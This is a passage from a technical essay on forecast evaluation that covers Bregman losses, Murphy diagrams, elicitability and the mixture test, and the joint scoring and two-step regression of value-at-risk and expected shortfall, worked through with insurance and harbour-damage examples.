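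Patton demonstrates each failure with an example, again using the exponential family with parameter a. In one example, a series that depends on its last five values is forecast with two crude rules, repeating the last value or averaging the last two. Both rules are wrong models, but they have no estimation error. Repeating the last value is better near a = 0, and averaging is better further away. Another example compares a correct model with all five lags to a model with only two, both with coefficients estimated from the previous 36 observations. The correct model is better near a = 0, but the smaller model is better once a is beyond about 0.4 in either direction, because it has fewer coefficients to estimate.

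These conditions almost never hold for real forecasters. Patton compares forecasts of US inflation from 1982 to 2016. Under squared error, the Federal Reserve staff rank first, followed by a survey of professional forecasters and then a survey of consumers. The consumers rank above the professionals once a exceeds about 0.5. But the sample is short, and no difference in average loss is statistically significant under any of the losses, so this reversal could be sampling noise. Patton's simulations, where sampling noise is small, are stronger evidence that such reversals occur under realistic conditions.

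Gneiting had allowed judges to announce a functional without specifying the loss, but Patton argues that this isn't enough. A forecaster with an imperfect model needs to know the exact loss to choose the best compromise, as the three slopes illustrate. Ehm and colleagues call this "a very valid point", but add that often no single loss is available. A national weather service, for example, has many kinds of users with different losses.

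The problem does not arise for every functional. *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* looks at forecasts of shares that add up to one, such as market shares. When there are more than two categories, all consistent losses for one kind of average of these shares rank any set of forecasts the same way, which is not true for the ordinary mean.

### Checking every loss at once

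There are infinitely many Bregman losses, but Ehm and colleagues found a way to check them all in one plot. It uses the *elementary score* S_θ(x, y), which equals |y − θ| if the threshold θ lies between the forecast x and the outcome y, and 0 otherwise. The integral at the end of the derivation of Savage's theorem already contains this score. Written out, it says

$$S(x,y) = \int \phi''(\theta)\,S_\theta(x,y)\,d\theta ,$$

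so every Bregman loss is a weighted mixture of elementary scores, with weights φ″(θ). (If φ has kinks, the weights become a measure that can put extra mass on single thresholds.)

An elementary score measures the cost of a bad decision. Suppose the harbour master can put up a barrier for θ thousand euros that prevents all damage that day. If they trust the mean forecast x, they pay for the barrier when x is above θ. Compared with somebody who knew the outcome, they lose θ if they pay for the barrier and no damage was coming, and 10 − θ if they skip it and damage of 10 occurs. In both cases the loss is S_θ(x, y).

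When a barrier costs 1, the weather forecaster recommends putting it up every day, and the average loss is 0.7. The fleet forecaster recommends it except when the fleet is away, and the average loss is 0.5. When a barrier costs 4, the weather forecaster recommends it only on stormy days and the fleet forecaster never does, and the average losses are 1.3 and 1.8. A *Murphy diagram* plots these averages against the cost θ. The two curves cross at about θ = 2.73. The fleet forecaster has the lower average loss below that cost, and the weather forecaster has the lower average loss from there up to 6. Squared error weights every threshold equally, while the Poisson deviance gives θ a weight of 1/θ and so puts more weight on cheap barriers, which explains the reversed ranking.

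One forecaster does at least as well as the other under every Bregman loss if and only if the first forecaster's curve is never above the second's. On a finite set of records, the difference between the two curves is a straight line between neighbouring forecast values, so it is enough to compare the curves at each forecast value and just below it.

Ehm and colleagues applied the diagram to 186 quarters of US recession forecasts. Professional forecasters had a lower average score than a statistical model based on interest rates at every threshold, so on these data they did better under any consistent loss. For inflation, professionals did better than consumers at low thresholds and worse at high ones, perhaps because the consumers' forecasts were closer during the high inflation before 1992.

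Delong and Wüthrich (2026), in *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*, compare auto-calibrated forecasts using *Lorenz curves*, which show how much of the forecast total comes from the cases with the lowest forecasts. If two forecasts' Lorenz curves don't cross, one forecast beats the other under every Bregman loss, but Delong and Wüthrich say that this is very rare in practice. They show that the Lorenz curves cross as many times as the Murphy curves do, and that if the curves cross only once, one forecast can still beat the other under a narrower class of Bregman losses.

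They also warn against the Gini score, which insurers often use to judge how well a model separates high risks from low ones. The score effectively weights the thresholds differently depending on the forecasts being evaluated. Two models can then be judged by different criteria, which is worse than having to choose one loss for both.

Sometimes the data limit the choice of loss. If a study follows machines for only 12 months, nobody knows the lifetime of a machine that is still running at the end. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) therefore scores quantile forecasts using only the part of the Murphy diagram up to the end of the study. The resulting score reflects decisions with thresholds in that period, and the ranking of imperfect forecasts can change with the length of the study.

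### Choosing a loss for a finite sample

If the model is correct, the choice of Bregman loss no longer affects the target, but it does affect how quickly the estimate converges. Suppose the conditional mean is bx and X is uniform between 0 and 1. The three formulas for the slope, including the ratio of sums for the Poisson deviance, then all converge to b. The table gives the large-sample variance of each estimate, multiplied by the number of records.

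| Conditional variance of Y | Squared error | Poisson deviance | QLIKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | infinite |
| x | 2.25 | 2 | infinite |
| x² | 1.8 | 1.33 | 1 |

The best loss has a weight φ″ that, evaluated at the conditional mean, is inversely proportional to the conditional variance, so noisy records count less. In the last row, squared error needs 1.8 times as many records as QLIKE for the same precision. QLIKE does badly in the other rows because it averages Y/X, and dividing by an X close to zero greatly magnifies even a little noise in Y.

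For a yes-or-no event with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), so the efficient weight is 1/(p(1 − p)). Ehm and colleagues find the same weight for the logarithmic score, the usual loss for fitting probabilities. They leave open which loss is best for estimation in general.

When the model may be wrong, fitting it with the loss that will be used to evaluate the forecasts gives the right compromise in a large sample. In a small sample, Patton notes, a more efficient loss can do better even though it leads to a slightly different compromise. An analyst with 50 noisy records might sensibly fit by Poisson deviance even if the forecasts will be evaluated by squared error. With 50,000 records, there is little reason to do so.

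Heavy tails are harder to deal with. The claim that costs more than y with probability $y^{-1.5}$ has a mean of 3, but about 3% of samples of 1,000 such claims contain one above 1,000, which alone adds at least 1 to the sample average. If the forecast is a constant, switching to another Bregman loss doesn't help, because they all give the sample average. With features, QLIKE can reduce the influence of records whose forecast is high, but the derivative φ″(g)(g − y) is still linear in the outcome, so at the same forecast, a large claim produces about a tenth of the derivative of a claim ten times its size.

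Comparing forecasts has the same difficulty. The expected difference between two forecasters' losses can be finite even when the outcome's variance is infinite, because φ(y) cancels. But the usual test of equal accuracy divides the average difference by its standard error, which may never stabilize with claims like these.

The Huber loss limits how much each claim can influence the forecast. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* notes that the target of this loss, unlike the mean, doesn't depend on how the distribution behaves in the tails. This is both an advantage and a drawback for an insurer. With a threshold of 3, the best forecast for the claim is about 2.12, and an insurer that charged this as a premium would collect roughly 30% less than the average cost of the claims.

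## Functionals that no single loss recovers

An insurer whose premiums are too low because it fitted them with the Huber loss can recover the mean by switching to a Bregman loss. But no single loss recovers the variance of a claim or the average of the worst claims, and the proof takes only a few lines.

### The mixture test

Suppose S is strictly consistent for T, and two distributions F₀ and F₁ have the same value t. Toss a coin, perhaps a biased one, to decide which of them the outcome comes from. The outcome then has the *mixture* distribution F_p = (1 − p)F₀ + pF₁, and its expected score is an average of the two expected scores:

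$$\mathbb{E}_{F_p}S(x,Y) = (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_{F_0}S(x,Y) + p\,\mathbb{E}_{F_1}S(x,Y).$$

The forecast x = t minimises both terms on the right, so it also minimises the left side. Because S is strictly consistent, T must equal t at the mixture, provided the mixture belongs to the class. Therefore, if an elicitable functional has the same value at two distributions, it has that value at every such mixture of them. This condition, which goes back to Osband's thesis, is usually called *convex level sets*, where a level set is the set of all distributions at which the functional has a given value.

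The mean passes this test because any mixture of two distributions with mean 3 also has mean 3. The variance fails it. An outcome that is certain to be 0 has variance 0, and so does an outcome that is certain to be 10, but their equal mixture has variance 25 because both values are 5 away from its mean. The standard deviation (5 for the mixture) and the interquartile range (10) fail in the same way. The variance also fails when the outcomes are uncertain. Brehmer calculates that mixing two distributions with equal variances and means μ₀ and μ₁, using weights p and 1 − p, raises the variance by p(1 − p)(μ₀ − μ₁)², so an equal mixture of two bell curves with variance 1, centred on 0 and 10, has variance 26.

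Expected shortfall (ES) at level 1/2 is the mean of the worst half of the outcomes. A certain loss of 2 has an ES of 2. So does a gamble that loses 0 with probability 3/4 and 4 with probability 1/4, because its worst half consists of 4s and 0s in equal parts. An equal mixture of the two loses 2 with probability 1/2, 0 with probability 3/8 and 4 with probability 1/8. Its worst half is one quarter 4s and three quarters 2s, so its ES is 2.5. The mixture has a higher ES than the gamble because 2s replace the 0s in the worst half.

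Banks use a level of 0.975 instead of 1/2. If the gamble loses 4 with probability 1/80 and 0 otherwise, the three values of ES at that level are again 2, 2 and 2.5. Gneiting used a similar pair of distributions to prove that ES is not elicitable, and noted that narrow continuous distributions can replace the fixed amounts.

### One output and one loss

Suppose somebody wants to train a network to output the conditional variance of the harbour damage, and the records contain three kinds of days.

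| Kind of day | Damage | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| A | always 0 | 0 |
| B | always 10 | 0 |
| C | 0 or 10, equally likely | 25 |

The loss must be lower for an output of 0 than for an output of 25 both when the damage is 0, to get A days right, and when the damage is 10, to get B days right. But then 0 has a lower loss than 25 on every C day, whatever the damage is, and a larger network or a longer record won't change this.

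Most models learn by minimising an average loss, so the restriction is broad. According to *Elicitation and Identification of Properties* (Steinwart, Pasin and colleagues, 2014), this kind of training can estimate the conditional version of a functional if and only if the functional is elicitable. The paper adds that the question of elicitability also arises for people who train in some other way but use an average loss to choose the model's settings or test the result.

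The argument applies only when a loss compares a single output with a single outcome and that output is itself the answer. The square of the mean, for instance, isn't elicitable, but one can train a model to predict the mean and then square its output. Variance and ES can each be recovered jointly with another functional. If a simulator can produce two independent outcomes Y and Y′ for the same X, squared error can also recover the conditional variance, because it is the conditional mean of (Y − Y′)²/2.

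### When passing the test is enough

For distributions with bounded densities, Steinwart and colleagues state two conditions that together make a functional elicitable if it passes the mixture test. The functional must be continuous, meaning that a small change in the probabilities of all events changes its value only slightly. It must also never be locally constant, meaning that arbitrarily small changes to the density can raise or lower its value.

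The proof is geometric. Under these conditions, the distributions with a value below t form a convex set, and so do those with a value above t. A flat boundary can therefore separate the two sets. Expectations are linear in the distribution, so a flat boundary is an equation of the form E[V(t, Y)] = 0, and V is an identification function. If we choose its sign so that E[V(t, Y)] is positive when t is too high, then

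$$S(x,y) = \int_{t_0}^{x} V(r,y)\,dr$$

has an expected value that rises as the forecast x moves away from the correct value in either direction. For the mean, V(r, y) = r − y, and the integral is half the squared error plus a term that doesn't involve x.

Lambert had published a similar theorem in 2012 for a narrower class of densities. Integrating V and then taking expectations requires V to be measurable in t. Steinwart and colleagues found that Lambert's proof of this measurability was wrong whenever there are infinitely many possible outcomes, and they needed a long additional argument to repair it.

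The two conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A tiny chance of an enormous claim can change the mean a lot, so the mean of an unbounded outcome isn't continuous in this sense, but it is still elicitable. For vectors of functionals, *Vector-Valued Property Elicitation* (Frongillo and Kash, 2015) shows that convex level sets are not enough in general.

A functional that is constant over large regions can pass the mixture test and still not be elicitable. Suppose the harbour office wants the forecast to be "red" if the chance of damage is above 1/2 and "green" otherwise. Any mixture of two "red" distributions is also "red", and the same holds for "green", so this functional passes the test. Now let the chance of damage rise from 0 to 1. The difference between the expected scores of the two colours changes linearly, from favouring green to favouring red, so at some point the two colours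 tie. Only one colour is correct there, which contradicts strict consistency. Counting both colours as correct at exactly 1/2 solves the problem. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) generalises this argument to show that a functional is not elicitable if it has different values at two distributions and takes only those two values on all their mixtures.

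### The mode

The mode, or most likely outcome, is elicitable for counts. A loss of 0 when the forecast x is exactly correct and 1 otherwise has expected value 1 − P(Y = x), which is lowest when x is the most likely count. If the outcome has a density, this loss can't identify the mode, because every exact value has probability zero and every forecast therefore has an expected loss of 1.

We can approximate the mode of a continuous density with a loss that is zero when the forecast is within a distance c of the outcome and one otherwise. The best forecast is then the midpoint of the interval of length 2c that holds the most probability. As c shrinks, this midpoint approaches the peak of the density, so the mode is a limit of elicitable functionals. The mode also passes the mixture test, because if two densities are both highest at t, so is any weighted average of them. Gneiting didn't know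 whether the mode was elicitable. Heinrich (2014), in *The mode functional is not elicitable*, proved that it isn't when the outcome can have any density. This made the mode the first functional known to pass the mixture test without being elicitable.

That proof relies on tall, narrow peaks. For example, a distribution can have probability 0.001 in a spike of width 0.0001 and the rest spread evenly between 0 and 1. The density is about 11 in the spike and 1 elsewhere, so the mode is in the spike, even though only about one outcome in a thousand comes from it. Moving the spike moves the mode but barely changes the rest of the distribution.

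*Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler, 2021) shows that the mode isn't elicitable even if every density is continuous and has a single peak. Suppose a strictly consistent score exists, and compare the forecasts 0.2 and 0.8. If the density on the interval from 0 to 1 is nearly flat with a slight peak at 0.2, the forecast 0.2 must have the lower expected score. As the peak flattens out, the density approaches the uniform density, so 0.2 does at least as well as 0.8 under the uniform distribution. A slight peak at 0.8 gives the opposite inequality, so the two forecasts have equal expected scores under the uniform distribution.

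The forecasts 0.2 and 0.8 also have equal expected scores under the uniform distribution on every interval that contains both points. Comparing the interval from 0 to 1 with the interval from 0 to 2 shows that their scores have equal totals over outcomes between 1 and 2, and the same holds for any other interval above 0.8 or below 0.2. The scores must then be equal for almost every outcome outside the interval from 0.2 to 0.8. A similar argument covers the outcomes in between. The score therefore doesn't depend on the forecast, so it can't be strictly consistent.

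The theorem of Steinwart and colleagues doesn't apply to the mode because the mode isn't continuous. Two almost identical distributions, one with a slight peak at 0.2 and the other with a slight peak at 0.8, have modes that are far apart.

The mode is also harder to recover indirectly than the variance, which can be calculated from the means of Y and Y². Dearborn and Frongillo (2018), in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval*, prove that no finite list of functionals with identification functions determines the mode, even if every distribution is a mixture of bell curves.

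Using a small c instead is risky too. Dearborn and Frongillo describe a simulation by Heinrich in which the density has two peaks of different heights. Heinrich tried six values of c between 0.001 and 0.5, with 1,000 simulated data sets for each. For every c, the estimated midpoint was closer to the higher peak than to the lower one in at most 438 of the 1,000 data sets, and the results got worse when c fell below 0.1. Such a narrow window contains only a few records, so which window contains the most depends largely on chance. The midpoint is elicitable for every fixed c, but this does not limit how much data one needs to find it.

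### Tails and shortest intervals

Insurers also want to know how heavy the tail of a claim distribution is. A standard measure is the *extreme value index*. If a claim exceeds y with probability $y^{-1.5}$, the index is 1/1.5 = 2/3, and for $y^{-3}$ it is 1/3. Any mixture of the two has index 2/3, even if only one claim in a million is of the heavy kind, because the heavy claims eventually dominate. The index passes the mixture test but is not elicitable, for the same reason as the warning light. At some mixture the reports 1/3 and 2/3 have the same expected score, although only 2/3 is correct. Brehmer and Strokorb prove that the same problem arises for every functional whose value at a mixture is the larger of the two original values. Asking for the whole distribution doesn't solve the problem, since they also show that a forecast with a badly wrong tail can score almost as well as the correct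 one under any proper scoring rule. A fixed quantile, even the 0.999-quantile, is not a tail property in this sense and is elicitable.

Forecasters often report the shortest interval that contains the outcome with at least 80% probability. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) shows that this interval isn't elicitable for classes of distributions that matter in practice. Suppose the number of damaged boats is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in one harbour, and 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1 in another. In the first harbour, "0 to 1" and "1 to 2" are both shortest intervals, so a strictly consistent score must rate them equally. In the second, only "0 to 1" is correct, so it must score better than "1 to 2". It then also scores better under the equal mixture of the two distributions, which contradicts strict consistency because both intervals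 hold exactly 80% there. This argument uses a stricter mixture test for functionals with several correct values, introduced by Fissler, Frongillo and colleagues in *Forecast evaluation of quantiles, prediction intervals, and other set-valued functionals*. The interval between the 0.1-quantile and the 0.9-quantile is elicitable and also holds at least 80%. Its usual score is the interval's length plus ten times the distance by which the outcome misses it.

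### Expected shortfall and bank regulation

The failure of ES caused more argument than the others because regulators were about to adopt it. Banks had long reported value-at-risk (VaR), usually the 0.99-quantile of their losses, which has two defects. It stays the same if all the losses beyond it double, and combining two portfolios can increase their total VaR. If each of two independent loans loses 100 with probability 0.008, each has a VaR of 0, but together they lose at least 100 with probability about 0.016 and have a VaR of 100. ES has neither defect. It is *coherent*, which means among other things that combining two portfolios never increases their total risk. In 2014 the Bank for International Settlements proposed ES at level 0.975, which is about as large as the 0.99 VaR when losses follow a normal distribution.

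Gneiting had written three years earlier that the lack of a consistent score "challenges the use" of ES as a predictive measure of risk, and that it was unclear how to assess and compare ES forecasts. Some risk managers came to see elicitability as a requirement. Expectiles at or above the mean are the only risk measures that are both coherent and elicitable, so they became the main alternative to ES. An expectile of similar size to the proposed ES has level τ = 0.99855. At this threshold, the average amount by which losses fall below it is 689 times the average amount by which they exceed it. I doubt many bank directors would find that easy to interpret.

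The reply to this objection is that assessing forecasts and comparing them are different tasks. Nolde and Ziegel distinguish traditional backtests, which supervisors usually use to check whether a bank's forecasts are correct, from comparative backtests, which compare two forecasting methods. Only comparative backtests need a strictly consistent score, so on this view supervisors could adopt ES without giving anything up.

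This reply is right about the distinction, but it makes testing ES sound easier than it is. Wang and Wei (2018), in *Risk Functionals With Convex Level Sets*, point out that convex level sets are also necessary for an identification function to exist. Suppose a supervisor checks ES reports with such a function, V(x, y), where x is the report and y is the loss, and the average of V should be zero when the report is correct. For a report of 2, the average must be zero both for the certain loss of 2 and for the gamble. It is then also zero for their mixture, so a bank whose loss follows the mixture can report 2 and pass, even though its ES is 2.5.

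The supervisor can catch this bank by asking for its VaR as well. If v is the VaR forecast at level α and e is the ES forecast, the average of

$$v + \frac{\max(Y-v,\,0)}{1-\alpha} - e$$

should be zero. The mixture has a VaR of 2 at level 1/2 and exceeds it by 2 with probability 1/8, so the first two terms average 2 + 0.25/0.5 = 2.5, and a report of e = 2 leaves a gap of 0.5. The VaR forecast needs its own check, which is the familiar count of exceedances.

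Traditional backtests have weaknesses for any risk measure. A bank with bad forecasts can pass if the record is too short to show that they are bad. In a simulation, Nolde and Ziegel also find that ranking forecasting methods by their test statistics can give unreasonable results. The comparative backtests they want to add are possible for ES if banks also report VaR, so non-elicitability is a good reason to require VaR as well but a poor reason to reject ES.

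## Joint elicitability and the two meanings of "conditional elicitability"

A supervisor who receives both a VaR and an ES from each bank can score the two together, although no scoring function works for ES alone. Two functionals are *jointly elicitable* if some scoring function S(a₁, a₂, y) has its lowest expected value exactly when both forecasts, a₁ and a₂, are correct. A simpler example than ES is the variance, which is jointly elicitable with the mean.

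### The variance and the mean

The variance is E[Y²] − (E[Y])², and both of these expectations are elicitable. If a forecaster reports a₁ for the mean of Y and b for the mean of Y², we can add the squared errors (a₁ − y)² and (b − y²)². The expected total is lowest when both reports are correct. To ask for the variance a₂ directly, substitute b = a₂ + a₁²:

$$S(a_1,a_2,y) = (a_1-y)^2 + (a_2+a_1^2-y^2)^2 .$$

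This is the revelation principle applied to pairs. It works because the mean and variance can be calculated from the mean and E[Y²], and vice versa. Squared error on Y² requires a finite fourth moment, so Fissler and Ziegel instead use the Bregman loss with φ(y) = y²/(1 + |y|), which requires only a finite variance.

On a stormy day in the harbour, the mean is 6 and E[Y²] is 60, so the variance is 60 − 36 = 24. The subtraction magnifies errors. If a program forecasts E[Y²] correctly but forecasts a mean of 6.5, it gets a variance of 17.75, and if it forecasts a mean of 8, it gets −4.

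It is safer to work in two steps. First fit the conditional mean m(X) by minimising squared error. Then calculate the squared residual (Y − m(X))² for every record and fit those to X, again by squared error. The second regression recovers the conditional variance, which is by definition the conditional mean of the squared residuals. If the first step gives m̂ instead of m, the second step recovers

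$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-\hat m(X))^2\mid X] = \mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X) + (\hat m(X)-m(X))^2 .$$

With a mean of 6.5 on stormy days, the variance is now 24.25. The residuals should come from records the program didn't use in the first step, because a program that has memorised its data leaves residuals of zero.

The mean has to stay fixed during the second step. If a programmer trained both outputs at once on the second loss, (a₂ − (y − a₁)²)², the outputs for stormy days would converge to a mean of 5 and a variance of 25, because damage of 0 and damage of 10 are both 5 away from 5, so the loss is always zero. The correct answers, 6 and 24, have an expected loss of 96.

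A different loss does allow training both outputs at once:

$$S(a_1,a_2,y) = \log a_2 + \frac{(y-a_1)^2}{a_2}, \qquad a_2>0 .$$

For every a₂, the best a₁ is the mean, which leaves an expected loss of log a₂ + Var(Y)/a₂. Its derivative with respect to a₂ is (a₂ − Var(Y))/a₂², so the best a₂ is the variance. Up to constants, the loss is the negative log-likelihood of a normal distribution, but it recovers the mean and variance of any distribution with a finite, positive variance.

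### VaR and ES

The variance is the lowest expected squared error that a constant forecast can reach. ES is also the lowest value of an expected loss, which suggests trying the same construction. Suppose an insurer holds a reserve a₁ against a claim y. Each euro of reserve costs 1, and each euro by which the claim exceeds the reserve costs 1/(1 − α), which is 10 if α = 0.9. The total cost is

$$L(a_1,y) = a_1 + \frac{\max(y-a_1,0)}{1-\alpha} .$$

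For positive losses, this gives a score for the pair (VaR, ES):

$$S(a_1,a_2,y) = \log a_2 + \frac{1}{a_2}\left(a_1 + \frac{\max(y-a_1,0)}{1-\alpha}\right), \qquad a_2>0 .$$

We can minimise its expected value by hand. Only L depends on a₁, so for any fixed a₂ we need the reserve with the lowest expected cost. For a continuous distribution, the derivative of that cost is

$$1 - \frac{P(Y>a_1)}{1-\alpha} .$$

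It is negative when a₁ is too low and positive when a₁ is too high, and it is zero when Y exceeds a₁ with probability 1 − α. The best a₁ is therefore the VaR, whatever a₂ is. The expected cost at that point is

$$\mathrm{VaR} + \frac{\mathbb{E}\max(Y-\mathrm{VaR},0)}{1-\alpha} = \mathrm{ES},$$

because the fraction is the average excess over the VaR among the worst share 1 − α of outcomes. What remains is log a₂ + ES/a₂. Its derivative is (a₂ − ES)/a₂², so the best a₂ is ES.

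For damage that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, the VaR at α = 0.9 is 9 and the ES is 9.5. The expected cost of a reserve a₁ between 0 and 10 is a₁ + (10 − a₁)²/2.

| VaR forecast a₁ | ES forecast a₂ | Expected cost of the reserve | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 3.251 |
| 9 | 12 | 9.5 | 3.277 |
| 8 | 9.5 | 10 | 3.304 |
| 8 | 10 | 10 | 3.303 |
| 11 | 11 | 11 | 3.398 |

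A forecaster who wrongly reports a VaR of 8 scores better with an ES of 10 than with the correct 9.5. So the joint score recovers ES only if it also recovers VaR.

Fissler and Ziegel assume a finite mean and a unique α-quantile, but this score still recovers ES when the quantile isn't unique. For example, on a calm day in the harbour with α = 0.8, every a₁ from 0 to 10 is a valid quantile and has an expected cost of 10, which is the ES.

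The mixture test that ES fails does not rule out the pair (VaR, ES). For the pair, the test applies only to distributions that have the same VaR and the same ES. At level 1/2, the certain loss of 2 and the gamble have the same ES, but their VaRs are 2 and 0, so they are not a counterexample.

Fissler and Ziegel published this result in 2016, and it surprised specialists. Until then, the only known way to recover a non-elicitable functional as part of a pair was to translate the pair into elicitable functionals and back, as with the variance. Frongillo and Kash had conjectured that there was generally no other way. Acerbi and Székely had proposed a score for VaR and ES in 2014, but showed only that the correct pair is a local minimum.

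### The general form

The logarithmic score belongs to a large family. With Z = L(a₁, y), the general form is

$$S(a_1,a_2,y) = (\mathbf{1}(a_1\ge y)-\alpha)(g(a_1)-g(y)) - \phi(a_2) - \phi'(a_2)(Z-a_2),$$

plus any function of y with a finite expected value. The first term is a quantile loss for a₁. The rest is a Bregman loss for a₂ with Z as the outcome, except that the term φ(Z) is missing. The score is strictly consistent for the pair if φ is strictly convex, the expectations are finite, and the function

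$$a_1 \mapsto g(a_1) - \frac{a_1\,\phi'(a_2)}{1-\alpha}$$

is strictly increasing for every permitted a₂. The last condition comes from the derivative of the expected score with respect to a₁, which for smooth g and a continuous distribution function F is

$$(F(a_1)-\alpha)\left(g'(a_1)-\frac{\phi'(a_2)}{1-\alpha}\right).$$

The first factor changes sign at the VaR. If the second factor is positive, the expected score falls until a₁ reaches the VaR and rises afterwards.

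The logarithmic score has φ(a₂) = −log a₂ and a constant g, so the second factor is 1/((1 − α)a₂), which is always positive. A quadratic φ is harder to use because φ′(a₂) grows with a₂, and g has to grow fast enough to compensate. Acerbi and Székely's score has this problem, so it requires a constant W, chosen in advance, such that ES is always less than W times VaR.

Fissler and Ziegel show that, on a rich enough class of distributions and with some smoothness, every strictly consistent score for the pair has the general form. They leave open which g and φ to use in practice. In their formulas, positive values are profits, so bad outcomes are in the lower tail. Coache and colleagues give the version for costs. One advantage of the logarithmic score is that converting euros to cents only adds log 100 to every score. The logarithmic score requires positive costs, but if costs can be negative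 and never fall below −C, one can first add C to all costs and forecasts.

### Conditional on a partner, or on information

Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2013), in *What is the best risk measure in practice?*, introduced the term *conditionally elicitable* for functionals that a forecaster can find in two stages. Their definition writes the functional as

$$\nu(P) = \gamma(P,\tilde\gamma(P)),$$

where P is the distribution and the partner γ̃ is elicitable. For every fixed number c, the functional γ(P, c) must also be elicitable. For the variance, the partner is the mean and γ(P, c) is the expected value of (Y − c)². For the ES of a continuous distribution, the partner is the VaR and γ(P, c) is the mean of the outcomes that are at least c.

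Fissler and Ziegel later used a slightly weaker definition. It requires the functional to be elicitable on each class of distributions for which the partner has the same value x. Brehmer and Strokorb express the condition as "its restriction to the class $\mathcal{F}_x$ is elicitable". Unlike the original definition, this version doesn't cover what happens if the forecaster gets the partner wrong. Under the original, squared error with a wrong mean c still recovers the expected value of (Y − c)². This matters because the first stage is never exact in practice.

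If a functional is jointly elicitable with an elicitable partner, it is also conditionally elicitable given that partner, because the joint score with a₁ fixed at the correct value is a score for a₂. Nobody knows whether the converse holds in general.

In papers on simulation and reinforcement learning, "conditional" often refers to the information set instead. Pesenti and colleagues write that one can estimate conditionally elicitable functionals "by minimising the expected score over arbitrary functions of the conditioning variables". Here the forecaster holds fixed the conditioning variables, such as the weather, rather than another functional. Under the conditions of the theorem for conditional functionals, every elicitable functional can be estimated this way, so the phrase describes a way of using elicitability more than a new kind of elicitability.

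| Target | Needs a partner functional | Needs forecasts that depend on X |
|---|---|---|
| Mean damage over all days | No | No |
| Mean damage given the weather | No | Yes |
| ES of damage over all days | Yes | No |
| ES of damage given the weather | Yes | Yes |

A conditional expectation therefore needs only the second kind of conditioning, and squared error with a single output is enough. Conditional ES needs both kinds, and it must be paired with the conditional VaR. Suppose the wind force is 5 or 10 with equal probability, and damage is uniformly distributed between 0 and twice the wind force. At level 0.9, the conditional VaR is 9 on the calmer days and 18 on the windier ones, and the conditional ES is 9.5 and 19. The VaR over all days is 16. If we use 16 as the reserve on both kinds of day, the conditional mean of L is 16 on the calmer days and 20 on the windier ones. The value for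 the calmer days is far too high, since damage on those days never exceeds 10.

Some papers switch between these meanings without noting the change. Coache and colleagues first use the original meaning, writing that "the CVaR is elicitable conditionally on the VaR" (CVaR is another name for ES, in which "conditional" refers to the tail). In the next sentence they treat "higher order elicitability or conditional elicitability" as a single concept, although the first term means joint elicitability. Their theorem on the "conditional elicitability" of certain risk measures then states that these measures are *jointly* elicitable with several quantiles, for distributions given a sigma-algebra. Pesenti and colleagues list ES beside the mean and VaR as an elicitable functional, and explain only in their appendix that ES must be paired with VaR to be elicitable.

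The algorithms in both papers train a VaR output together with the ES output, so the loose wording causes no error there. But a reader who is told that ES is "conditionally elicitable" could take this to mean "given covariates" and build a network with only one output.

### Fitting ES in two steps

Once we have the conditional quantile q(X), conditional ES is an ordinary conditional expectation:

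$$\mathrm{ES}(Y\mid X) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,q(X)+\frac{\max(Y-q(X),0)}{1-\alpha}\;\Big|\;X\right].$$

So squared error works again. In *Learning Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall*, Barrera, Crépey and colleagues (2022) first fit q with the pinball loss. They then calculate the quantity in square brackets for each record and regress it on X by least squares, or equivalently regress its excess over q(X). With a wind force of 5 and q = 9, a day with damage of 4 contributes 9, and a day with damage of 9.6 contributes 9 + 0.6/0.1 = 15. The average over all days with a wind force of 5 is 9.5.

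Emmer and colleagues describe a different second step, which takes the mean of only the outcomes above the fitted quantile. The two methods agree if the quantile is correct, but an error in the quantile affects them differently. In this example, the correct quantile is 9 and the correct ES is 9.5.

| Fitted quantile | ES from the regression on all records | ES from the mean of outcomes above the quantile |
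|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 9 |
| 8.8 | 9.52 | 9.4 |
| 9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 9.2 | 9.52 | 9.6 |

An error of 0.2 in the quantile changes the first estimate by 0.02 and the second by 0.1. The reason is that the VaR minimises the expected cost of the reserve, and a smooth function is nearly flat around its minimum. If q̂ is the fitted quantile on a day with X = x, the regression on all records overestimates ES by

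$$\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_{q(x)}^{\hat q(x)}(F_x(u)-\alpha)\,du \;\approx\; \frac{f_x(q(x))}{2(1-\alpha)}\,(\hat q(x)-q(x))^2 ,$$

where f_x is the conditional density. The integral is the excess pinball loss of q̂, so the bias is never negative. It is small for small errors, but not for large ones: with a fitted quantile of 8, both methods are off by 0.5. The division by 1 − α also matters at the levels that banks use. At α = 0.975, the bias is 40 times the excess pinball loss.

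He, Tan and Zhou (2022), in *Robust Estimation and Inference for Expected Shortfall Regression with Many Regressors*, call this insensitivity *Neyman orthogonality*. The equation that determines the ES fit also contains the quantile's parameters, but its derivative with respect to them is zero at their true values. In a linear model with n records, the error in the quantile is of order 1/√n, so its effect on ES is of order 1/n, which is negligible next to the second regression's own error of order 1/√n. *High-Dimensional Expected Shortfall Regression* (2023) credits the two-step method to Barendse (2020) and notes that the quantile error doesn't affect the large-sample distribution of the ES estimate. *Expected Shortfall Panel Regression* (2026) applies the same idea to many units observed over time, with a separate quantile regression for each unit.

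A neural network may learn the quantile more slowly than a linear model. If its quantile error shrinks only like n^(−1/4), the effect on ES is of order 1/√n, which is no longer negligible.

The alternative is to fit both functions at once by minimising a joint score. He et al. point out that, in a linear model, this score is neither convex nor differentiable for any permitted g and φ. An earlier method by Dimitriadis and Bayer therefore used a derivative-free search, which may stop at a point that isn't a local minimum. In the two-step method, the first problem is convex and the second has an explicit solution. Barrera et al. tried both approaches with neural networks and found that the two-step method worked better. It also let them reuse the hidden layers of the VaR network, so that learning ES took only a linear regression.

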